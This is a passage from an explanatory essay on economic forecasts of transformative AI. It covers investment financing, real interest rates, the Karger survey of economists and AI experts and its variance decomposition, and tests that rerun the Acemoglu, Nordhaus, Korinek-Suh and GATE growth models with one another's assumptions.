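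How companies pay for data centres makes the assumption harder to accept. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five companies' investment to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. They increasingly rely on leases, private loans and separate companies set up to hold the debt, which can hide how much they owe. When others bear more of the losses, a company's willingness to build is weaker evidence that the project will be profitable.

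Overbuilding would not prove that AI had failed, however, because investors can put too much money into a technology that does transform the economy. American railways grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to a peak of 254,000 in 1916, and companies eventually abandoned more than 60% of that track. Yet income per head nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910.

The five companies invested $381 billion in 2025, about 1.5% of the roughly $25 trillion that GATE's planner would have spent that year. Investment on this scale conflicts with Acemoglu's estimate if the companies are right about its returns, but it is far too low to support GATE's default forecast.

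### Real interest rates

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a different market test in 2023, in *AGI and the EMH*, and developed it in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. (Halperin also co-wrote the network model of research with Davidson.) Their test relies on the tendency of real interest rates to rise when people expect to be much richer. The standard equation is

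r = ρ + γ·g

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ measures impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1% and γ at one, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%.

Interest rates should also rise if people expect AI to kill everyone, since savings would then be worthless. Long-term rates were low in 2023, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI of either kind within about 30 years. This test has an advantage over surveys because anyone who disagrees with the market can make money by betting against it.

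By the spring of 2026, 30-year American government bonds returned about 2.7% a year after inflation. This rules out that investors generally expect explosive growth, but not that they think it possible. Suppose they think growth will either stay at 2% for 30 years or jump to 30% after the first ten. In the fast case, people end up about 230 times as rich, so a promise of $100 in 30 years is worth almost nothing to them today. A 10% chance of that case therefore cuts the bond's price by about 10%, which raises its yearly return over 30 years by only about 0.35 percentage points. A 50% chance would raise it by about 2.3 points.

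Wachter and Wachter get a similar result from their model. In the model, long-run growth averages about 7% a year, but it comes in rare jumps, and cautious people save in case the next jump does not arrive. If people are moderately averse to risk, the interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point even when AI makes up the whole economy. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about three points, so a change in expectations might be easier to see in the stock market than in bonds. Faster growth would also make government debt easier to repay, which could lower the return on American government bonds by 0.2 to 0.4 points and hide much of the rise in the interest rate.

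Higher interest rates would also be ambiguous evidence. In July 2026 the Transformation Tracker counted real interest rates as mild evidence of transformation. But Furman points out that the AI boom is adding to demand in an economy that the Federal Reserve already considers to be at full employment, with inflation above its target. The Federal Reserve raises rates in response to extra demand, and would do so even if nobody expected the new data centres to make the country much richer.

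## What economists and AI specialists forecast for the same scenarios

Market prices combine investors' expectations about AI with their expectations about its effect on the economy. Surveys can measure the two separately, so they can test a claim Tom Cunningham made in 2025 after comparing the published growth forecasts: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics" (quoted by Karger and colleagues).

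Cunningham thinks forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and differ little on its present effect on the economy, how fast it will spread, or how well it can replace human services. Many economists assume no further progress in their forecasts. Acemoglu comes close to this, because he took his savings per task from experiments with AI from 2023 or earlier. If Cunningham is right, economists and AI specialists who assume the same AI capabilities should predict about the same growth.

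Karger and colleagues asked both groups to do that and reached the opposite conclusion. Even when economists assumed that AI would outperform people at most tasks by 2030, their median forecast for growth in the late 2040s was only 3.5% a year. Disagreement about AI's effects also accounted for far more of the spread in their growth forecasts than disagreement about its progress.

### Who answered and what they assumed

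The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. Of the 69 economists, 43 study growth and technology and 24 study the economics of AI. The other two were among the especially prominent economists, such as Nobel laureates, whom the researchers also invited. The 52 "AI experts" were 27 people from AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers. The survey also included 38 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the American public.

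About 3% of the 4,866 experts invited finished the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues gave more weight to the answers of under-represented groups. The weighting changed the results very little, but it can't correct for differences other than experience and continent, such as an unusual interest in AI.

Respondents read three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the *slow* scenario, AI is a good assistant that writes literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the *moderate* scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and self-driving taxis can go anywhere a human driver could. In the *rapid* scenario, it outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. AI systems that do research finish years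 of work in months or even days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person is today. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how many firms use it, and the instructions reminded respondents that regulation or technical difficulties could delay adoption. Each respondent gave a probability for each scenario, then forecast growth under each one and overall.

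On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% probability, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. The table shows average probabilities and median growth forecasts for the United States. "2030" means average yearly growth from 2025 to 2029, and "2050" the average from 2045 to 2049.

| Group | Chance of rapid scenario | 2030 growth, overall | 2030 growth, if rapid | 2050 growth, overall | 2050 growth, if rapid | 10th to 90th percentile, 2050 if rapid |
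|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 18.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

No group's median forecast was close to the 30% growth that Davidson considered, but some individual forecasts were much higher than the medians. Under the rapid scenario, at least a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 10% or more in 2050, while three-quarters of the economists expected 4.5% or less.

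The economists do expect AI to make some difference. Their overall forecast of 2.5% is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for the late 2020s. Those eight are all close to 2%. The two available forecasts for the late 2040s are 1.3% and 1.6%.

The 2030 figures are a weak test of what people think very capable AI would do, because the five-year average ends before the scenario's deadline at the end of 2030. If growth were 2.4% for four years and 7% in the fifth, the average would be only 3.3%. The 2050 figures are a better test, because by then AI would have been better than people at most tasks for about 15 years. The median economist still expects the economy to grow no faster than it did in some past decades.

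In the rapid scenario, economists also expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, so labour productivity would grow a little faster than output, at 4.0% a year. They expect labour's share of income to fall from about 55% to 45%. That would leave capital with about 55%, well short of the 80% at which growth reaches 20% in Nordhaus's model.

### Splitting up the disagreement

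To find out what economists disagree about, Karger and colleagues divided the variance of the economists' forecasts (how widely they spread around their average) into four parts. Two parts measure differences between forecasters, over which scenario will happen and over how fast the economy will grow within a given scenario. The other two measure each forecaster's own uncertainty about those same questions.

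Their example has two forecasters. Forecaster A gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Weighted by these probabilities, A expects growth of 4.4% and B expects 2.8%.

Most of that gap comes from the probabilities. If B accepted A's 40% probability but kept his own growth figures, his overall forecast would rise to 3.8%, closing about two-thirds of the gap. If he accepted A's growth figures but kept his own 10% probability, his forecast would fall slightly, to 2.6%.

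The decomposition expresses this in terms of variance. Average growth across the two forecasters is 7.6% in the rapid scenario (weighted toward A, who gave it a higher probability) and 2.2% otherwise, a difference of 5.4 points. A and B differ by 30 percentage points on the probability of the rapid scenario, which moves their growth forecasts apart by 0.3 × 5.4, or 1.6 points. Two numbers 1.6 apart have a variance of about 0.65, so disagreement about that probability accounts for 11% of the total variance of 6.05. Disagreement about growth within each scenario accounts for only 3%.

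The economists' answers show a very different pattern.

| Source of variance in growth forecasts | A and B | Economists, 2030 | Economists, 2050 | AI experts, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78 in 1,000 | 78.7% | 75.3% | 65.1% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 31 in 1,000 | 16.1% | 19.4% | 31.1% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 784 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
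| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 107 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Nearly 84% of the variance in the economists' forecasts for 2030 comes from each economist's uncertainty about their own forecast, rather than from disagreement among them. Disagreement about AI's effects accounts for about 50 times as much variance as disagreement about AI progress. A typical economist is more uncertain when assuming the rapid scenario.

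### Why the 0.3% is so small

Economists disagree about AI progress. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This disagreement contributes little to the differences in their growth forecasts because they think the rapid scenario would hardly change growth.

In the decomposition, the contribution from disagreement about progress equals the variance of the forecasters' probabilities multiplied by the square of the difference in expected growth between the scenarios. The published figures imply that, for 2030, economists expect the rapid scenario to add about one percentage point to growth. If they expected it to add seven points and their probabilities stayed the same, disagreement about progress would matter as much as their present disagreement about effects. If they all expected it to bring 30% growth, disagreement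 about progress would matter about 15 times as much as their present disagreement about effects.

Cunningham's claim could therefore be true of people who expect explosive growth from advanced AI, even though it is false of these economists. If two people both think AI that replaces workers would make the economy grow by 30% a year, the main thing they can still disagree about is when it will arrive. Economists who expect such AI to add one percentage point to growth can disagree by decades about when it will arrive and still make nearly identical growth forecasts.

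The decomposition also measures disagreement *within* each group, not the gap between economists and forecasters from the effective altruism community. Karger and colleagues repeated it with economists and AI experts combined and got a similar result for 2030, 15.5% against 0.4%. But few if any of those AI experts seem to expect growth like GATE's, so the combined result doesn't measure that gap either.

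The median forecasts of economists and AI experts are further apart when both groups consider the same scenario. Their overall forecasts for 2050 are 2.5% and 3.0%, a gap of half a point, while their forecasts for the rapid scenario are 3.5% and 5.3%, a gap of 1.8 points. Both groups also give that scenario nearly the same probability. If they differed mainly about AI progress, their forecasts should be closer when the scenario is the same. The medians are therefore better and more direct evidence against Cunningham than the 0.3%, at least for the kinds of people who took part.

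According to Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu give explosive growth by 2100 about a 50% chance if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. The median economist gives growth above 7% in the late 2040s only a 10% chance, assuming AI outperforms people at most tasks by 2030. The two forecasts cover different dates and assume different AI, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap. Economists and forecasters who take explosive growth seriously therefore seem to disagree about the economics as well.

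### Weaknesses in the survey's evidence

Two respondents can accept the same scenario but imagine different AI, such as systems that barely qualify as "rapid" or systems far beyond that threshold. The decomposition counts any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is small, because respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

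That answer is less convincing for 2050, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 but not over the following two decades. Two respondents could both forecast growth in the "rapid" scenario even if one thinks AI progress will stall in 2031 and the other expects it to continue. Among AI experts, disagreement within scenarios rises from 14.3% of the variance for 2030 to 31.1% for 2050, and some of the increase may come from different views about AI after 2030. Those differences could also explain the widening gap between economists and AI experts.

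The decomposition also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement about which of those two will happen counts as disagreement about effects. This probably matters little, because economists' median forecasts for 2030 are similar, at 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one. Their disagreement about the odds of each would therefore account for perhaps one or two percent of the total variance, out of the 16.1%.

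The treatment of extreme outcomes is a bigger problem. For the overall and rapid-scenario forecasts, respondents gave their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for growth, and Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to those three numbers. Someone who saw a 5% chance of 30% growth could give the same three numbers as someone who saw no chance of it. But that 5% chance would add about 36 to the variance, and the variance of all the economists' 2030 forecasts together is only 2.2. The researchers also capped growth at 10% in the pooled distributions to keep outliers from dominating. The results therefore describe disagreement about fairly ordinary outcomes, while the case for taking explosive growth seriously often rests on a small or moderate chance of an extraordinary outcome.

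Respondents also saw a chart of past growth as they answered, which Karger and colleagues suggest may have tied the forecasts too closely to history. The public's answers give this some support. Their median overall forecast for 2030 was 2.4%, exactly the recent average and almost the same as the economists' forecast, although few of them can have had a model of economic growth. The chart probably moved every group's forecasts closer to past growth rates, but it can't explain everything, since AI experts saw it too and still expected 5.3% in the rapid scenario.

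### The reasons economists gave

Respondents also explained their forecasts in writing. Karger and colleagues used a language model to identify and count the themes, and checked the results by hand. Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption to explain why very capable AI would raise growth only modestly, with electrification, cars and personal computers as precedents.

Karger and colleagues also report that some economists in the survey expected trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and lower immigration to offset part of AI's benefit. Some thought shortages of energy and chips, or the years it takes to build power plants and data centres, would limit growth. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain growth of 10% or more, because none ever has.

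Forecasters can measure how long a power plant takes to build and include it in a model, whereas the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth is a prior. That prior deserves some weight because many technologies have raised hopes of a lasting acceleration that never came. But the rapid scenario is also unprecedented, since no earlier technology outperformed people at most tasks. Relying on past growth rates means assuming that this difference matters little, which is the point in dispute.

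Population ageing and slow adoption only partly explain economists' growth forecasts. Ageing would slow growth in all three scenarios, so it helps explain why their overall forecast is only 2.5%, but not why the rapid scenario adds so little. Slow adoption is a good explanation for 2030, when economists expect generative AI to assist with 24% of working hours even in the rapid scenario. It explains less about 2050, when they expect that share to reach 62% but growth to be still only 3.5%.

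That forecast is cautious by the bottleneck formula from the growth models. Extending the economists' medians to 2050 makes the economy about 40% larger in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. If machines cost nothing and displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, automating 29% of tasks would produce that gain, even in the worst case for growth, where tasks are almost impossible to substitute for one another. In the rapid scenario, AI is better than people at most tasks.

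The forecast could still be right if the machines remain expensive, if firms use them mainly to assist people, or if displaced workers do badly in their new jobs. Lower labour force participation would explain little of the forecast, because economists expect 55% of adults to be in the labour force in the rapid scenario and 59% in the slow one. The survey doesn't show which explanation economists had in mind, or whether they calculated the effect.

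Some economists wrote about disasters rather than delays, saying that war, social collapse or the loss of human control over AI could lower growth. One described a scenario in which AI destroys most of civilisation and growth falls to zero. A low growth forecast can therefore come from someone who expects AI to have enormous harmful effects.

The fifth of respondents with the highest overall forecasts for 2030 emphasised scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh demographic and political problems. Some doubted that American GDP would still be a useful measure, and wondered whether it would include economic activity in space. Other economists agreed that faster research was AI's most promising route to higher growth. One wrote that moderate effects were likely everywhere except in innovation, where rapid progress would be "a game changer". The growth models of Jones and Tonetti and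 of Davidson and colleagues also differ most on this mechanism.

### A second panel and an open letter

In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of specialists who answer monthly surveys, received a shorter version of the same questions. Its economists expected faster AI progress than those in the main survey. Their median probability was 20% for the rapid scenario, compared with 10% in the main survey, and 25% for the slow scenario, compared with 40%.

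The panel's economists gave a median growth forecast of 2.5% for 2030, the same as the main survey's economists. For the rapid scenario, their median was slightly lower, at 3.0% against 3.3%. For 2050, they expected growth of 3.0% overall and 4.0% in the rapid scenario, each half a percentage point higher than in the main survey. But the two surveys asked different people, so neither the higher probabilities nor the higher growth forecasts show that anyone changed their mind.

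The unchanged figure for 2030 fits the decomposition. If the rapid scenario adds about one percentage point to growth, making it ten percentage points more likely raises expected growth by only about 0.1 points. Further advances in AI could therefore convince economists that the rapid scenario is likely without changing their growth forecasts much. Those forecasts would change substantially only if economists revised their view of how such AI affects the economy.

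A later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped to run the first one, suggests similar caution. Roughly four in five people in each group thought the world would have changed little by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). That judgement is about the world in general and does not include a growth rate.

In July 2026, Acemoglu and more than 200 others signed an open letter, which might suggest that economists' views have moved much further. The first signatories included 16 Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Cunningham organised the letter with Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Anton Korinek. Within days it had nearly 2,000 signatures.

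Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) prints the full warning, which is a few sentences long. It begins, "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." According to the warning, this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as higher living standards. It calls for economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

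The letter contains no growth forecast or probability. Its only claims are that AI "may" advance and "could" transform the economy, so someone who thought this had a 5% chance of happening could reasonably sign. Axios attributes the broad support to the organisers' decision to keep the text short and vague. The main objection Axios reports, from John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, is also about policy rather than growth. He agreed that AI might have big effects but objected to asking policymakers to steer it before they know what they are doing.

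Some signatories, including Jason Furman and Acemoglu, have published modest forecasts. Acemoglu repeated his a month before he signed. He explained that he wants developers to redirect AI towards helping workers, because he sees the pursuit of artificial general intelligence as a plan to displace people from meaningful work.

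## Running the models with each other's assumptions

Forecasters in the survey assumed the same AI and still disagreed about growth. The models allow a stricter test, because anyone can keep one model's equations and put in another forecaster's numbers. Acemoglu and Nordhaus never published such tests, so the results here for their models come from simple arithmetic on their formulas and are illustrations, not forecasts. The researchers who built two other models have published their own tests.

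### Optimistic inputs in Acemoglu's formula

Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI saves about 14% of the total cost of each task it affects, but he expects it to affect only 4.6% of tasks. If it affected every task, his formula would give a productivity gain of about 14% over ten years, or 1.3% a year. That is more than 20 times his result, but it closes less than a twentieth of the gap between his result and GATE's 30% a year.

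Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek published a similar calculation in 2023, which Cunningham summarises. They assumed that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work is 60% of the economy. Multiplying these gives an 18% gain over ten years. In their most optimistic projection, they also added one percentage point a year for faster innovation. Only this separate addition makes growth permanently faster.

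A larger result needs a larger saving per task. If AI halved the cost of everything, the country could make twice as much with the same labour and equipment. Over ten years, that is growth of about 7% a year. Acemoglu's formula would give a gain of only 50%, because it treats the percentage saved as the percentage gained. The two are nearly equal for small changes, since a 1% cut in costs allows 1.01% more output. But a 90% cut allows ten times as much output, which is a gain of 900%, and the formula would give 90%.

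Even without that error, Acemoglu's formula limits how much AI can raise output, because AI saves only labour costs, which are 53.5% of total costs. If all labour became free, costs would fall to 46.5% of their old level and output would rise to 2.15 times its old level. Over ten years, that is growth of 8% a year, about a quarter of GATE's figure.

The boost would also end, because the formula counts the saving on each task only once. If the doubling took two years, growth would be 41% a year, but only for those two years. The formula leaves out the feedback from output to machines or research that a lasting acceleration needs.

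Limiting AI in *GATE* to Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks removes nearly all of the model's explosive growth. Suppose AI did those tasks for free and in unlimited amounts, and the displaced workers moved to other tasks. With GATE's default elasticity of substitution between tasks, about 0.6, its labour equation implies that the economy's effective workforce would grow by 13%. Output would grow by the same amount once firms had added ordinary capital in proportion, or 1.2% a year over ten years. A forecaster can therefore get Acemoglu's result from GATE mostly by changing one number. Even free labour does not bring his formula near explosive growth, so getting GATE's result from it requires new equations.

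### Faster capital growth in Nordhaus's odds rule

In Nordhaus's model, the ratio of capital's share of income to labor's share grows at (σ − 1)/σ times the growth rate of effective capital per worker. Suppose capital's share starts at 35%, close to its long-run American level, and σ is 1.25. For the share to reach 80%, the level at which growth passes 20% a year, this ratio must rise 7.4-fold. Effective capital per worker must then rise by a factor of 7.4 to the fifth power, or about 22,600.

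The table shows how long that takes at three continuous growth rates. At a continuous rate of 100%, a quantity becomes 2.7 times as large in a year. The last column starts from a capital share of 3%, which is roughly computers' share of income in American business, according to Jones and Tonetti's figures.

| Growth of effective capital per worker | Years to 80%, starting from 35% | Years to 80%, starting from 3% |
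|---|---|---|
| 15% a year | 67 | 162 |
| 50% a year | 20 | 49 |
| 100% a year | 10 | 24 |

The slowest rate is close to the rate at the start of Nordhaus's own simulation and gives nearly the same date. The fastest is close to the trend in AI, where effective compute triples every year, a continuous growth rate of 110%. At that rate, Nordhaus's equations produce a singularity within about a decade, which eliminates the gap in dates between him and forecasters who expect explosive growth in the 2030s.

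However, the ten-year figure assumes that all capital grows as fast as AI hardware, which is a very small part of the total. GATE's default inputs include a world capital stock of about $450 trillion and spending on AI compute of $200 billion a year.

The last column fits Nordhaus's definitions better, since only information capital counts as capital in his model. In that column, the singularity is 24 years away at the fastest rate, still far sooner than his estimate of a century. But computing would have to sustain that rate until effective capital per worker reached 36 billion times its current level. By default, GATE caps improvement at 100,000-fold per dollar for chips and about 10,000-fold for algorithms, so this path would reach both limits and still require 36 times as many chips.

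The elasticity matters even more than the starting share. With Nordhaus's higher estimate for American business, 1.08, the ten years become 27 and the 24 years become 66. If the elasticity is below one, the capital share does not reach 80% at any growth rate.

That "never" depends on the structure of Nordhaus's model, in which machines do not take over new tasks. They do in *Data-Driven Automation*. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, a low σ means that better machines reduce capital's share while new automation raises it. The effect of new automation is larger here because machines become more productive in newly automated tasks about as fast as in the old ones. With σ at 0.5, Nordhaus's equations therefore produce stagnation while these produce a rising capital share, and swapping inputs between the models cannot reconcile the two results.

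### One task-based model with very different results

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) is the clearest published test of how a model's inputs affect its results. It sets σ at 0.5, a value at which output per person in Nordhaus's model would eventually stop growing. But the economy in Korinek and Suh's model grows at about 2% or 18% a year, depending on which tasks machines can eventually do and how soon.

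They divide work into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, understanding a student's question and recognising the expressions on students' faces. A new occupation, such as writing prompts for AI, only recombines old tasks, so the model has no new tasks in Acemoglu's sense. Tasks differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them, and progress in computing raises the limit of what machines can handle each year. Either machines or people can do tasks below that limit, but only people can do tasks above it.

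At first, people are scarce and work only on tasks that machines can't do, which act as bottlenecks. As machines become able to do more tasks, firms have to spread their capital more thinly, while workers crowd into the tasks that remain. Eventually it pays to put some people back on tasks that machines could do. Output is then

Y = A·(K + L)

where K is capital, L is labour and A is productivity. Machines and people have become interchangeable for the next bit of work, so wages fall to what a machine earns. This happens when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches K/(K + L), whatever the value of σ. At the paper's starting level of 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour, the threshold is 82%.

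If the economy stays in this state, its long-run growth rate is

g = (A − ρ − δ)/η

where ρ measures impatience, δ is the rate at which capital wears out and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Korinek and Suh set A at 0.5, ρ at 4%, δ at 10% and η at 2, which gives 18%. They use these values in all four of their scenarios and change only the assumptions about tasks.

| Scenario | Which tasks machines can do | Growth of output | Wages |
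|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | About 2% a year | Rise with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | 18% a year in the long run | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | The same 18%, reached sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon, but never all | Slows as only hard tasks remain | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

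The dates of 5 and 20 years come from a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the study, calls the distribution of task complexity the key difference between the scenarios. Changing that distribution and the date, while keeping the same equations, closes more than half of the gap between 2% and 30% growth.

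AI Frontiers traces the disagreement between Acemoglu and Korinek to the same input. In its account, Acemoglu thinks AI will struggle with a distinct class of hard tasks, while Korinek thinks difficulty rises gradually and AI will keep mastering harder tasks. It calls the difference between their results 25-fold, but this compares Acemoglu's gain over ten years with Korinek's growth in a single year. The yearly difference is about 250-fold.

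Under the paper's formula for saving, people would have to invest 56% of output to sustain 18% growth. If they invested 25%, full automation would bring growth of only 2.5% a year, because each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year and a tenth of the capital wears out. In the earlier illustration of Erdil and Besiroglu's argument, investing 25% of output was enough for 30% growth, because each AI worker produced twice its cost every year. Economists who agreed that AI would do all work could still disagree about growth by a factor of ten if they disagreed about how much a machine produces relative to its cost.

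Growth in this model can be fast without full automation. If machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, output grows at x/(1 − σ), up to a maximum of 18%. The business-as-usual scenario sets x at 1%, which gives 2% growth. Jones and Tonetti's historical rate for American private business, 1.7%, would give 3.4%, and their rate for the computer industry, 4.2%, would give 8.4%. At a rate of 9%, output and wages would both grow at the full 18%, even though people would always have some tasks left.

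If machines take over 1.75% of the remaining tasks each year, almost exactly the historical rate for private business, the model produces 3.5% growth, the median surveyed economist's forecast for the rapid scenario. The economists did not use this model, but their forecast is consistent with expecting very capable AI to change the economy at the pace of past automation.

Korinek and Suh also changed the equations, with more extreme results. When they added an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, that accounted for a tenth of total income, growth eventually stopped, and wages in the business-as-usual scenario peaked after about ten years. When they let machines do research as well, output reached infinity soon after the tenth year of the simulation.

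In the research version, growth explodes once machines do enough of both production and research. If machines do the same share of each, and ideas become harder to find as quickly as Jones and Tonetti assume, the threshold is 75%. This version sets σ at one, so the machines' share of production equals capital's share of income, which was about 42% in American business in 2023. Sceptical assumptions about research therefore delay the explosion in this version but cannot prevent it if automation continues. A fixed resource could prevent it, and Korinek and Suh expect that one eventually would, though they did not combine the two extensions.

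### Slower automation and stronger bottlenecks in GATE

Epoch AI has published some results from running GATE with more cautious assumptions. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that the default version predicts 23% growth in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. They therefore turned on three optional settings together, under which developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors see a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks, and workers who lose their tasks never move to others.

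These settings lower GATE's growth figure to 12% at 40% automation, from over 20% at 30% automation in the default run. This closes about half of the gap with ordinary growth while automation is partial, but growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

Potlogea and Ho found that much stronger bottlenecks also typically failed to prevent a large acceleration. The default elasticity of 0.6 comes from studies of capital as a whole, so by Jones and Tonetti's reasoning it is too high for tasks. The bottleneck formula shows why using their 0.3 instead changes so little. If AI went from doing none of the economy's tasks to 90% of them, with unlimited machines and enough ordinary capital, output would rise 27-fold even with an elasticity of 0.3. That is growth of 39% a year if the change takes ten years, or less than 9% a year if it takes 40.

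Slower automation is thus the more powerful change, and in GATE it depends mostly on how much computation full automation needs. Epoch AI's documentation takes this number from Cotra's 2020 report. The default is 10^36.5 calculations, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41, while the largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25. GATE's planner crosses that gap quickly by investing enormous sums. If effective compute merely tripled every year, crossing it would take about 23 years, or 32 years at the top of Cotra's range. (This leaves out what developers could gain by letting AI think for longer.)

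Growth would be fast for part of that time. In the default version, AI can do about 20% of tasks a little before the halfway point and then takes over the rest in about 12 years. Even with Jones and Tonetti's elasticity, output could grow by about 30% a year for most of those 12 years if firms used each new capability at once and had enough machines. Replacing the planner's investment with a steady trend therefore delays explosive growth from the 2030s to the 2040s. To remove it, a forecaster has to assume slow adoption, a shortage of machines or other capital, or tasks that AI never learns to do.

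The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, raised a problem that none of these tests can address. GATE keeps the elasticity between tasks constant, but the relationship between people and AI will probably change. AI that now does routine work and makes experienced staff more valuable might later supervise or replace those staff. Golub thinks many of the model's qualitative predictions could be fragile if the elasticity changes over time or differs across the economy. GATE also keeps the list of tasks fixed. If new tasks that needed people kept appearing, such as taking part in trials of AI-developed drugs, the economy might never reach full automation.

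### Horizon, comparison and scope

A forecaster has to decide how far ahead to look before choosing any inputs. Acemoglu chose ten years. Nordhaus's simulation ends in a singularity, but growth stays ordinary for the first few decades, so its first ten years alone would look like a forecast of modest growth. When economists at the International Monetary Fund applied Acemoglu's framework to Europe, they looked only five years ahead because, according to Cunningham, the framework does not capture long-term transformation. That horizon suits the framework, but it means that their estimate of about 1% over five years is hardly evidence about what AI will do by 2050.

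A long horizon has the opposite effect. Davidson asked whether explosive growth would begin by 2100, which gave developers almost 80 years to build AI that could replace workers. A later deadline can only raise the probability. Because Davidson and Acemoglu were answering different questions, Davidson's figure of at least 10% and Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year could both be right, and exchanging inputs would not reveal this.

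Forecasters also have to decide what AI resembles. Goldman Sachs expects AI to raise annual productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points for ten years, and Cunningham quotes its comment that this is roughly the boost that followed the electric motor and the personal computer. These comparisons are useful because the early gains from those technologies also fell short of expectations. But if a forecaster takes the size of the effect from electricity, new facts about AI can't change the estimate much. Evidence that AI can do a whole job would matter only if it persuaded the forecaster to use a different comparison.

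GATE compares AI to workers, whose number grows as fast as people can pay for chips. Golub doubts that an economist would naturally make this comparison. Firms switch copies of an AI model on and off as they need them, so he thinks algorithms and specialised equipment accumulate, not labour. The equations might be the same either way, but the choice affects which evidence seems relevant. Someone who thinks of AI as equipment will look to the history of investment, such as how long factories took to adopt electric motors, which may seem to have little relevance if AI is a population of workers.

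Both sides also borrow numbers from forecasters who make the same comparisons. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, published a model in which AI adds 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth. It took that figure from Goldman Sachs and from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, so its agreement with them is not independent support. GATE and Davidson's work both use inputs from Cotra's report. Agreement among several models in one tradition may therefore reflect a single judgement.

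The third choice is whether to consider full automation at all. Acemoglu's framework leaves it out. *GATE* assumes that enough computing and innovation will eventually automate any task, and that AI without a body can replace people even in physical work. In the paper's version of its setting for uncertain investors, they may doubt that full automation is possible, but it always turns out to be. The setting therefore tests how doubt affects investment, but not what would happen if full automation were impossible.

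Growth could be explosive for a period even if the doubters are right that some tasks will remain a permanent bottleneck. If AI could never do more than 80% of tasks, GATE's labour equation would still allow output to rise about 59-fold at its default elasticity and tenfold at an elasticity of 0.3, given unlimited machines and enough other capital. So growth over the next few decades depends more on how fast AI takes over the first 80% of tasks than on whether it will ever do all of them, which matters most for growth in the long run.

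Less extreme choices of scope, such as which kind of AI to include, also have large effects. RAND, an American research institute, ran a growth model twice, once with AI that acts as an independent agent and once with AI that is only a tool. Growth from 2025 to 2045 was 3.8 percentage points a year higher with agents, a difference several times as large as most economists' estimates of AI's entire effect. The scenarios are not predictions, and the one with agents assumes that developers solve AI safety problems.

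Modellers sometimes leave out an effect more for mathematical reasons than because of what they expect to happen. *GATE* omits AI's effect on research in the rest of the economy, partly because including it would often make future consumption infinite, which the model's method of choosing investments can't easily handle. This omission lowers its forecasts.

Potlogea and Ho are unusually open about how expectations can affect their modeling. They left their three cautious settings off by default, because adding more and more obstacles raises the question of whether they are "forcing the model to produce a particular desired outcome". Leaving out real obstacles raises the same question. Researchers may stop looking for obstacles once the model predicts the growth rate they expect, whether that is 12% or 3%.
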